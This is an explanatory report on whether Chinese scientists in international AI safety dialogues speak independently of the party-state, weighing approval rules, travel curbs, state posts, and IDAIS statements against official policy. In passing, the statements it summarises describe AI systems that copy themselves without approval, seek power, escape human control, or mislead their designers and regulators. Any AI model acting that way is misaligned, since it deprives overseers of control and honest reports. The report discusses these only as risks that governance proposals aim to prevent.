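# How independent Chinese academics are in international AI safety dialogue

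## The dialogues, the people and the three positions

Prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists have met five times since October 2023, outside government channels, to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. These meetings are called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Each has produced a joint statement, which participants sign as individuals and which binds no government. Separate talks between Chinese and American security experts have run since 2019.

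Most of the Chinese participants work at universities and institutes with close ties to the state, so outsiders disagree about whose views they are hearing. Some think the participants speak for the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs. Others think they are experts who express their own convictions within political limits. A third group sees them as a channel that Beijing leaves open because it is useful for sending and receiving signals.

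### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks, and Track I means talks between governments. China and the United States held their first Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former US official, calls it "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to try again. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a first session took place as part of that September's trade talks. Two days after that report, *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two countries had agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round of the dialogue due in November.

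The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines Track 1.5 dialogues as those in which officials, attending in an unofficial capacity, meet private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of a Chinese–American dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought together serving and retired officials and officers and think-tank staff. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 between Chinese government agencies and an American group that included the Asia Society, with AI on the agenda.

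In Track II dialogues, nobody takes part in an official capacity. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. USIP notes that participants usually know their government's position but aren't necessarily expected to defend it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, similarly says that participants may have links to government, but the others take them to be speaking personally. The arrangement also appeals to governments. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, says on the Brookings podcast that it gives them "total deniability" about whatever comes out of the talks.

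So a government connection does not by itself make a Track II participant a delegate, but some participants are more closely connected than others. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Peter Jones warns that nobody can define the practice by who attends, because participants range from people entirely outside official life, through non-officials very close to their governments, to officials "acting in their private capacity."

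Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to stand closer to government, on average, than Americans. They reasoned that the Chinese government has a stronger hold over universities and companies and takes a more direct part in developing advanced AI. This could limit what Chinese participants say, they warned, and change how everyone else interprets it. (Heide, the third author, is also a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that runs IDAIS.)

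Some writers extend the term "Track 1.5" to cover private people who act under something close to instructions. By that definition, IDAIS would not be a Track II process if the Chinese scientists take instructions.

### From Beijing in 2019 to London in 2026

The older series began in Beijing in October 2019. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings organised it with two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Fu and Allen (2020), who helped to lead the first three meetings, describe them in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The second was in Munich in February 2020 and the third was a video call that October. The meetings were about military AI. The experts discussed which targets AI weapons should never attack, how to keep humans in charge of the weapons, and which data should be off-limits for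 training or tampering. They kept the talks confidential for over a year. Later rounds took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

The two institutions had held 14 rounds of dialogue by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS and Edelman's Chinese counterpart, writes that Track II talks between the two countries now also cover loss of control over AI systems and AI-enabled cyber and biological threats.

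IDAIS began with a different worry, that AI systems could escape human control. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, arranged the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, now organises the dialogues. The places, dates and hosts below come from IDAIS and, for London, from Tsinghua University's Chinese-language notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

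| Meeting | Date | Convenors and hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, with FAR.AI as organiser |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS, which lists no separate host |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum with the Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
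| London, at the Royal Society | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

At the first meeting, in Ditchley, the signatories from Chinese institutions all came from computer science or the AI industry. In Beijing five months later, they also included a policy scholar (Xue Lan), a former vice minister of foreign affairs (Fu Ying), and executives from the AI company Zhipu and from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Three of the Beijing signatories had led or were leading the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory.

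The scientists also began to take their conclusions to officials. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and presented a list of red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should ever have. They met senior officials again in Shanghai. The wider attendance may be due entirely to the venue, since it is easier for a busy official to cross Beijing than to travel to Oxfordshire. But one would also expect wider attendance if the party-state had begun to take an interest.

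### Five participants

Andrew Yao, who heads two computing institutes at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) ranks him among the most outspoken Chinese figures on severe AI risk.

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Like Yao, he signed the first three IDAIS statements.

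Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which came out months before the first IDAIS meeting.

Xue Lan studies public policy, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

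Fu Ying is a retired diplomat who was ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines and later chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to the note on one of her essays. She founded CISS, and IDAIS lists her as a signatory in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

Yao, Zhang and Zeng are computer scientists, Xue is a policy scholar and Fu is a former diplomat, and there is no good reason to expect them all to be equally independent. Whether an AI system can deceive its operators is a technical question, so a ministry has little reason to take an official position on it, and a computer scientist's reputation abroad depends on getting it right. A policy scholar needs access to officials in order to advise them, so Xue has more to lose by contradicting the government than a theorist does, but also a better chance of persuading it. As a diplomat, Fu spent her career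 stating her government's position.

In the 2020 article on the Brookings talks, a pair of essays, Fu shows the diplomat's habit of writing about what her country wants. She cites proposals by Xi Jinping and the foreign minister, and declares that "China is ready to work with the U.S." on governing AI. In the other essay, John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, cautions that the shared conclusions are those of the experts and not necessarily of their governments. This is only one pair of essays, and Fu may believe everything she wrote.

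### The three positions

On the **spokesman position**, Chinese participants in effect speak for the state, whatever their job titles. Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, grants in The Washington Times (2026) that many Chinese scholars are capable, but argues that virtually every exchange with them brings in only approved opinion, because contradicting the party can end a career or bring criminal punishment. China Brief's *The Party's One-Way Approach to People-to-People Exchanges* adds that the Chinese side vets, trains and guides the people it sends. In CIPS's *China-Canada Dialogue* (2021), a veteran of Track II meetings in Asia complains that Beijing's participants come only to deliver a message. These claims are about exchange with China in general, and they apply to Yao or Zeng only if AI scientists are typical of the people Beijing sends abroad.

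The **semi-autonomous position** is that the participants are experts with their own convictions who work within political limits. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, call Yao, Xue and Fu policy entrepreneurs, people outside the top leadership who work to get an idea adopted as policy. They judge that the experts behind CnAISDA, the network launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. They also describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China, which gives scholars both a motive to stay on good terms with the party and some hope of influencing it. Gardels makes a stronger claim in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a report on the Venice meeting, and places hope in "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. The weakness of the semi-autonomous position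 is that someone with a well-rehearsed message would also appear concerned.

The **sanctioned-channel position** is that the party-state permits and watches the contact because unofficial talks let it send signals and learn things with little risk. The Hoover Institution has reported that Chinese universities and think tanks need central-level approval for such dialogues. The timing of some talks also supports this position. Wang, in *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks*, described a surge of Track II meetings in the weeks before Xi and Biden met in November 2023.

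Washington does this too. That same month, Pentagon and White House officials gave a group of retired American officers questions to explore when they met their Chinese counterparts in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2024). Control over access can also give a government leverage. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, mention a complaint among US policymakers that America sometimes has to make concessions just to get a dialogue.

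Scholars of Chinese policymaking use terms that match these positions fairly well. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, lists several ways researchers have described experts' influence on policy. Experts may mirror policy, signal it, or form an "epistemic community", a network whose shared expertise gives its members a voice. Mirroring fits the spokesman position, signalling fits the sanctioned channel, and the epistemic community fits the semi-autonomous expert.

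Each position implies something about what an observer should see.

| | Spokesman | Semi-autonomous | Sanctioned channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may participants travel? | When the state has a message to deliver | When their own work calls for it, except in tense periods or on sensitive subjects | When the state wants this particular contact, for example before a summit or while official talks are frozen |
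| What will they say? | The official line, which changes when the line changes | What they believe, with silence on forbidden subjects, and much the same at home as abroad | A range of views on subjects that the state wants to explore |
| Do they ever depart from official policy? | Never on anything that matters | Sometimes, mostly by going further or earlier than the government has | Yes, while the state can disown them and still finds them useful |
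| Do their ideas reach policy? | No: ideas run from the state to the scholar | Some do, slowly and in altered form | What they learn abroad reaches officials, who adopt it if it suits plans they already have |

Several of these predictions are hard to tell apart in practice. A Chinese scientist who repeats official policy gives no evidence for one position over another, because all three predict this most of the time. One who calls for a measure a year before the government adopts it looks semi-autonomous. But USIP notes that officials use unofficial talks to float "trial balloon" ideas, so someone who believes in the sanctioned channel will suspect that officials were testing the measure through the scientist. A departure from official policy that harms the speaker is better evidence of independence, since neither a spokesman nor a licensed messenger has much reason to accept that harm.

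Travel poses a different problem. The sanctioned-channel position explains a rush of meetings before a summit, but it explains equally well why the Brookings–Tsinghua talks survived years of hostility, when an unofficial channel was more valuable. Because the position can explain meetings both when relations improve and when they worsen, neither case gives it much support. To be testable, it has to predict that the state will permit a given contact when it needs that contact and stop when it no longer does, whatever the scientist prefers.

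### What "independent" can mean

The semi-autonomous and sanctioned-channel positions can both be true of the same person on the same trip, because the first is about what the scientist thinks and how much of it they say, and the second is about why the state lets them go. A state that wants to learn what foreign researchers really think has good reason to send someone those researchers respect. The main disagreement is between the spokesman and semi-autonomous positions, over who decides what the participant says.

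"Independent" can mean four things. Independence of belief means a person reached a view by their own reasoning. Independence of speech means they can state that view, including the parts officials would dislike. Independence of movement means they can attend a meeting without anyone's permission. Independence of mandate means they carry no instructions and represent only themselves.

A scientist can have the first and lack the other three. Yu's argument is about speech, so it would hold even if every Chinese signatory privately believed in the IDAIS statements. Singer and colleagues argue mainly about belief. The approval rules that the Hoover Institution describes restrict movement, and are not direct evidence of what a traveller thinks.

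Mandate is the awkward one, because Western participants would like Chinese colleagues to speak freely but would also like to learn from them what Beijing will do. The freer a participant is of instructions, the less that person's words reveal about the government. Western participants sometimes have a mandate too. The retired officers who flew to Beijing in November 2023 brought questions from the White House, and the signatories in Venice included an employee of the AI company Anthropic and an executive of a Singaporean government agency.

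## How the Chinese state employs, supervises and licenses academics

All five participants described above have a base at a public institution, either Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Academy answers to the State Council. The state funds and supervises both institutions, regulates their dealings with foreigners, and can stop their staff from leaving the country.

### Employers and party committees

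Every public university in China has a party committee, and by law the university president works under its leadership. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes the committee's role at the Chongyang Institute, a think tank at Renmin University in Beijing. A private investment firm paid to set up the think tank. MERICS judges that the university's party committee probably has little effect on its daily management or research topics. But the staff know that the committee can veto an activity or start party disciplinary proceedings.

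Pressure on academics has grown over the past decade. In a 2016 speech on ideological work in universities, Xi Jinping described teachers as "engineers of the human soul" whose task was to safeguard party leadership. Mokry (2025) reports in a War on the Rocks article, *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, that investigations and dismissals of individual scholars rose sharply from 2017. Eric Siyi Zhang (2022) writes in a LeidenAsiaCentre study, *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges*, that the education ministry issued guidelines in 2016 requiring universities to assess academics partly on their compliance with the party's narratives.

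This pressure is strongest in the humanities and social sciences. Eric Zhang notes that other disciplines may have little to do with ideology, and that natural scientists are much less likely to face political interference in their work. If that holds for computer science, Xue Lan works under closer ideological supervision than Andrew Yao, although they have the same employer.

### Think tanks and the pishi system

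MERICS sorts Chinese think tanks into three types, by the strength of their ties to the party-state.

| Type | Place in the system | Example | Freedom and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | A unit inside a party or government body, whose leaders hold bureaucratic rank | The State Council's Development Research Center | The most direct influence on decisions and the tightest control, though insiders may argue openly among themselves |
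| Semi-official | Part of a public university, academy or association | The Chongyang Institute; the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Considerable choice of research topics, under a parent institution's oversight |
| Civil | A registered private body with no public parent | The Center for China and Globalization | The least direct influence; since 2017 a sponsoring authority has reviewed staffing, seminars and foreign exchanges |

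Even civil think tanks, which might seem the most independent, can lose their legal registration if they lose their sponsor. Unirule, a private institute that five economists founded in 1993 to promote market reform, had to close in 2019. The Center for China and Globalization calls itself independent, but MERICS treats the claim with caution because of possible links between the centre and the party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates people outside the party. The centre responded that it belongs to neither the party nor the government.

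Most of the academics in the AI safety dialogues are semi-official under this scheme. The label fits Xue's and Fu Ying's centres at Tsinghua, which study policy. It fits Yao's computing institutes less well because they do technical research. CnAISDA is hard to classify at all because its legal status is unclear.

In January 2015 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy on "think tanks with Chinese characteristics". It defines them as non-profit bodies that serve the party and government in making decisions. They are supposed to advise officials, explain policy to the Chinese public and make China's voice heard abroad. According to MERICS, their role abroad extends to Track 1.5 and Track II meetings, where their messages must align with official talking points. The leadership has since given 29 institutions the title of "national high-end think tank", and their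 work can reach the top of the party-state.

Eric Zhang points out that the same document contains a promise to simplify the rules for conferences and exchanges with foreigners. On paper, then, the leadership wants more contact with foreigners and wants it to be useful, which is roughly the sanctioned-channel position. But the intended use differs by field. Zhang finds that planners want social scientists to promote China's views abroad and natural scientists to bring home knowledge that Chinese industry needs. A computer scientist at a safety meeting belongs with the natural scientists, so an official who approved the trip on those grounds would care more about what the scientist heard than what they said.

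Advice reaches China's leaders partly through the pishi system. A pishi is a comment that a leader writes on a report, to approve it, give instructions or ask for more. Officials also use the system to commission studies, sometimes with funding. MERICS gives as examples a study of urban transport and background papers for a leader about to meet foreigners. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua, explained reports by the United Nations and the World Bank to the leadership, and some of his work reportedly earned an approving pishi from Li Keqiang, then premier. Outsiders cannot see pishi, but think tanks and universities compete for them as a measure of their influence.

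This gives Chinese scholars a reason to attend foreign meetings whatever they believe, because they come home with material for reports that few of their colleagues have. Scientists who are worried about AI can use the reports to warn a minister, and those who went abroad to collect information can use them to pass it on. The system is harder to reconcile with the view that these scholars are strictly spokesmen, because leaders have little reason to pay for studies from people who can only repeat what the leaders already think.

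### Who approves a meeting

The Hoover Institution found that Chinese hosts needed central approval to hold meetings in China, and that officials vetted both the topics and the foreign participants. This finding is based on interviews in 2018 with 17 analysts, nearly all of them China specialists, at 11 think tanks in Washington and New York. New rules also generally limited think-tank scholars and professors to one foreign trip a year, and the authorities even held passports to make private travel harder. Some Chinese visitors to American think tanks brought barely disguised lists of questions, most often when a summit was near, and their hosts presumed that officials in Beijing had written them.

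About half of these interviewees had served in the US government, and all but one travelled to China for work. They knew the subject well, but they described Chinese regulations as outsiders. The dialogues they mentioned covered topics such as nuclear weapons and cyber policy, so their experience may have little bearing on a meeting of computer scientists.

Eric Zhang, drawing on Chinese documents, describes a procedure called *shenpi* ("review and approve"). Before an activity with foreigners, an academic applies to the university's international office, and some applications also go to the government. In 2019 the education ministry let 75 leading universities, including Tsinghua, decide for themselves on trips abroad and invitations to foreign scholars, but it kept control of international conferences. Six top universities could organise such conferences without approval in the early 2000s,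 until the ministry withdrew that permission in 2007.

If that division of powers still held in 2023, Tsinghua could have approved a professor's trip to the first IDAIS meeting in Ditchley itself, but the later meetings in Beijing and Shanghai would have needed government approval. Senior officials met the scientists in both cities, so the government very likely gave it. The state seems to have had more control over the meetings in China than over those abroad.

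Universities can be as strict as ministries. Some administrators regard the paperwork as protection against risk, according to a Chinese Academy of Sciences newspaper that Eric Zhang cites. Universities have also extended *shenpi* (approval) to activities that used to be exempt, including interviews with foreign media. In August 2020 Peking University told staff and students to seek approval at least 15 days before joining an online conference with a foreign host. The advocacy group Human Rights in China called the notice a serious threat to academic freedom in its comment and translation (HRIC, 2020), but scholars in mainland China told Times Higher Education that it was no major shift from current practice (*Elite Chinese institution puts limits on joining foreign webinars*, 2020). Eric Zhang found almost identical rules at universities in different parts of the country and suspects central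 coordination, although he found no published government order.

In 2015 the education ministry limited work trips abroad to five days for one country, eight for two and ten for three, and delegations to six people. Eric Zhang traces these limits, which can look political, to Xi's campaign against corruption and waste. The ministry also forbade travellers to bring their spouses, which makes much more sense as a way to prevent holidays at public expense than as ideological control.

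Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international studies at Peking University, criticised restrictions on academics' contact with foreigners in a 2021 proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the party-state's main advisory assembly. He wrote that some institutions required approval before any meeting with a foreigner, at least two people to attend, and a detailed written report afterwards. Some also barred scholars from meeting the same foreigner more than twice a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'*. An expert who obeyed that rule could still attend an annual dialogue, but would find it hard to write a joint paper with someone they met there. Jia's examples are anecdotes, and they probably come from his own field of international relations.

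Jia (2021) opened *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories* with a remark by Xi praising openness, then argued that scholars who never meet foreigners give the government bad advice and cannot explain China to the world. He did not ask for academic freedom. The article first appeared in the assembly's own newspaper, so a Chinese professor could say in public that state controls had gone too far if he presented this as concern for the state's interests. The semi-autonomous position predicts roughly this kind of criticism.

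### Who may leave the country

Scientists with approval to attend a meeting may still be barred from travelling. China has long restricted travel by officials and executives at state firms, and Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* (May 2026) reports that "prominent college researchers" have also been restricted for years. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) likewise mentions long-standing passport holds on academics and public employees.

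People in private AI companies used to have more freedom. Some engineers had to report travel plans but didn't always need approval. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 against visiting the United States because it was concerned about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. Bloomberg, citing an earlier Wall Street Journal report, says the advice went to both founders and researchers and was not a ban.

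Bloomberg's May 2026 report described a firmer measure. Government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The agencies chose people by their importance to the country, and no longer only by rank or employer. Bloomberg's anonymous sources could not say how many people the rule covered. In September, the authorities told some AI and semiconductor executives that their spouses and children would need approval too, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean account of further Bloomberg reporting.

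New exit-and-entry rules took effect the same month. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that the authorities can now stop citizens who have broken technology export rules from leaving if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit illegal acts abroad that harm national security or interests can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. HRIC (2026) reports that no court takes part in that decision and that a central department can impose the ban, as can a provincial government once an embassy or consulate has verified the conduct.

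Signing a statement about AI risk breaks no obvious law. But AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, as saying that the offences under the new rules "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He also said that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only when the government applies them. An approval procedure at least lets scientists know before they leave whether a trip is allowed. Under the new rules, travellers could find out on returning home that someone had objected to what they did abroad, and fear of this could make them more cautious than having to apply for approval does.

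Bloomberg and Nusca each mention academics only in a phrase, and neither names a professor whom the authorities stopped from going abroad or says how many need permission. The 2025 advice doesn't explain why all five IDAIS meetings took place outside the United States, since three of them came before it. The London meeting was in April 2026, a month before Bloomberg reported the stricter rules for private firms. Those rules could still affect IDAIS, because executives from Zhipu and ByteDance signed the Beijing statement in 2024, and people in such jobs may now need the kind of permission that some professors have needed for years.

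The new curbs are meant to stop technology from leaking abroad, and they can obstruct a scientist even if nobody in government objects to his opinions. A computer scientist with valuable technical knowledge may therefore have more trouble travelling than a policy scholar like Xue, although Xue has more reason to be careful about what he says. The curbs also complicate a test of the sanctioned-channel position. If Chinese scientists stopped attending foreign safety meetings now that official talks on AI have begun, the reason might be that Beijing no longer needed the channel, or that it had become more worried about secrets.

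### Posts and honours

Several participants also hold posts or honours from the state. Xue advises the State Council. In 2019 the science ministry set up a national expert committee on AI governance, with Xue as chair and Zeng among the members. Yao gave up his American citizenship and became a full member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2017. In June 2024 Xi wrote him a letter to mark twenty years since he returned to teach in China.

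Fu's official career was the longest, and the Hoover Institution's interviewees recalled how she worked before she retired. They said she partnered mainly with scholars sympathetic to Beijing and kept out people with challenging views. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, she hurried to see an analyst with ties to the incoming administration, but lost interest when it became clear that the analyst would not get a government job. She also said she hoped some participants in one joint project would enter the government, because otherwise the project would not have been worth much. These accounts are good evidence that Fu used unofficial contacts as a channel while she was in office. They are weaker evidence about her conduct in retirement, and no evidence about Yao.

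Critics have held Xue's and Zeng's state posts against them, but most governments put leading scientists on committees, and a seat may reflect loyalty, expertise or both. Mokry treats advisory roles and official recognition as signs of proximity to the state, and finds that proximity can help experts' ideas reach policy even when the leadership shows little interest in advice. On that measure, Xue's chairmanship makes him worth listening to, whether ideas pass from him to the state or from the state to him.

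Honours may make it safer for scholars to speak, since MERICS suggests that high standing in Chinese intellectual life can give them some protection when they depart from the official line. Xi's letter gives Yao more to lose in a quarrel with the government, but officials would also look foolish if they punished a man whom Xi had just praised.

### From control to content

Miles Yu argues in The Washington Times that Chinese scholars offer only approved opinions because the party can punish dissent on any matter. He says Beijing also selects the foreigners who take part. It has shut out Frank Dikötter and Perry Link, two critical scholars of modern China, while the Western experts it regularly invites tend to stay within acceptable limits.

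Yu is right that a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, and Chinese scholars have described the effect themselves. Eric Zhang cites Wang Wen, the nationalist head of the Chongyang Institute, who writes that colleagues avoid international debates on sensitive subjects because it is hard to persuade foreigners while sticking to the official narrative. Remarks abroad can also bring trouble at home from officials, peers or social media users. Chen Wenling, an economist at a think tank in Beijing, has called for a "mistake-tolerance mechanism" for what academics say abroad, which suggests that they can be penalized for mistakes.

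The threat of punishment explains what Chinese scientists leave out better than it explains what they say. It keeps a scientist from criticising Xi at a meeting in Venice, but it gives them no obvious reason to fly there and warn that AI systems might deceive their operators. A scientist who thought the warning was nonsense could stay at home. Many do, because international ties don't count in Chinese academics' career evaluations, according to Eric Zhang, and the paperwork is tedious. Those who go must want to, or must have some other reward, which can be large. A Chinese think-tank director told one of the Hoover Institution's interviewees that his university's party secretary had paid him a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars for bringing a prestigious group of Western specialists on China to the country.

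MERICS reaches a less sweeping conclusion than Yu from much the same facts. It describes Chinese think tanks as neither "mere executors of the party's will" nor autonomous agents, and says they are allowed some autonomy as long as they serve the party-state's goals. It finds that those who actively support government positions increasingly dominate Track 1.5 and Track II meetings, but that hundreds of smaller think tanks focused on technical or narrow issues can still work relatively freely. AI safety was that sort of issue for a long time, though this is less clear now that two presidents have discussed it.

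The report's test case is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which Beijing supports Moscow politically. Feng Yujun, a Russia specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, has consistently criticised the invasion and urged China to keep its distance from Russia. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at the Tsinghua centre that Fu founded, has written in the Financial Times that China is restraining Russia from more drastic steps, such as using nuclear weapons. MERICS offers three explanations for such departures from Beijing's position. The author may be brave, or the state may tolerate the author because the dissent is useful, for instance to make Europeans hope that China will abandon Russia. Officials may also have arranged the dissent to make a friendly voice more credible.

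These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, as MERICS admits. It advises more suspicion of messages aimed at foreigners, in a foreign language or a foreign newspaper. Zhou's articles fit that description and flatter Beijing, so it is reasonable to guess that the state deliberately tolerated them or arranged them in advance. Feng's years of criticism are harder to explain as a service to the state. Both men were able to publish, which counts against Yu's claim that dissent on even the smallest matter is too dangerous to attempt, though it doesn't show that either man was free to say whatever he liked.

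Mokry looks for ideas that appeared in experts' writing before they appeared in official rhetoric. Analysts at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, which had only loose ties to the central government, set out reasons and methods for reforming global economic governance. The leadership, which was asking think tanks for advice at the time, then gave the subject more attention. This sequence counts against the spokesman position that ideas pass only from the state to scholars. However, an official could have mentioned a plan to a friendly analyst long before announcing it, so that the analyst's article came out first. Mokry warns against reading such work as objective scholarship, because the same experts shape policy, repeat official narratives and explain China's position to foreigners.

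The rules themselves cannot settle the matter, because they apply equally to people who believe what they say and to people who say what they are told. Suppose that 50 out of 100 Chinese AI scientists think advanced AI could escape human control. If the government allows them to say so but doesn't press anyone to, roughly those 50 will speak, and a warning from one of them is good evidence of belief. If the government makes everyone say so, all 100 will speak, and the chance that any one of them means it stays at one in two. If the government forbids the subject, hardly anyone will speak, and a scientist who does so anyway almost certainly means it. The party committee, the approval form and the power to withhold a passport exist in all three cases. (Real cases are messier, since ambitious people take up subjects that officials seem to like without anyone telling them to.)

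The text of a rule also doesn't show how officials use it. A 1981 code of conduct forbids Chinese personnel to form personal relationships with foreigners, and Eric Zhang observes that literal enforcement would have made most academic exchange of the past four decades impossible. Refusals would reveal more than rules. If officials had removed loss of control from a dialogue's agenda, or refused to let a scientist known for warning about it attend, outsiders would learn that the subject itself was sensitive. Neither Jia nor Bloomberg's sources give such an example, but a scientist or organiser who needed permission for the next meeting would have a good reason not to mention one.

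## What Chinese participants say in public, compared with official policy

Anyone can compare a joint statement with the Chinese government's policy at the time. Its demands may match the policy or go beyond it. Chinese participants may also avoid a subject or repeat the government's wording on it.

Comparing public statements with official policy gives limited evidence of independence, because scientists who repeat the policy may believe it, and those who go further may have had permission to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suspects that the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a role in global AI governance, and a government with that motive would benefit from scientists who sound worried. Joint statements are also compromises, so any phrase may have come from any participant, and a signature shows only that the signatory could accept the whole text. That is still informative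 when the text contains something the signatory's government has never accepted.

### Five statements beside official policy

The table pairs each IDAIS statement with an official text of roughly the same date. The names come from the organisers' list, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*; Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), for Shanghai; and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety research firm whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

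| Statement | Main demands | Chinese signatories include | Official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models; shutdown of systems that cross a red line; a third of AI research spending on safety | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines; access to world markets only for countries that enforce them | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu | Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 |
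| Venice, September 2024 | Proof of safety before release; an international body; ways for states to check each other's claims | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers; verifiable red lines; research on systems that are safe by design | Yao, Xue, Fu | Politburo study session, April 2025; Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |
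| London, April 2026 | Legal thresholds for testing and delayed release; safeguards for open models | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | World AI Conference chair's statement, July 2026 |

The scientists at Ditchley wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. Developers would have to convince regulators that their most advanced systems would not cross red lines, and shut down any system that did, along with every copy.

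Eleven days earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry also wanted AI to stay under human control, testing matched to the level of risk, and action against misuse by terrorists. But it described the dangers only as "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and proposed no registration, shutdown or spending target. The two texts also conflict over open source, since the ministry wanted AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms", whereas the scientists wanted governments to keep track of open-source copies.

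Chinese diplomats had already used stronger language than the ministry's. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, selected quotations that suggest China would cooperate. In a briefing to the Council, Zeng warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, printed his remarks. So talking about losing control of AI was already acceptable before the first IDAIS meeting. The Ditchley signatories went beyond official policy mainly in what they wanted governments to do about it.

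In March 2024, Chinese participants agreed to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, act to increase its own power unduly, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. It also says that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross these lines. It proposes that countries whose regulations fail an international audit should lose access to global markets.

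Four months later, the party's Central Committee adopted a 50-page resolution on reform at its Third Plenum. The resolution's one clause about AI safety is a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* quotes the clause, along with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it the clearest sign so far that concerns about AI safety had reached the top of the party. The clause does not specify any risk, and it follows a promise to strengthen cybersecurity in the same sentence.

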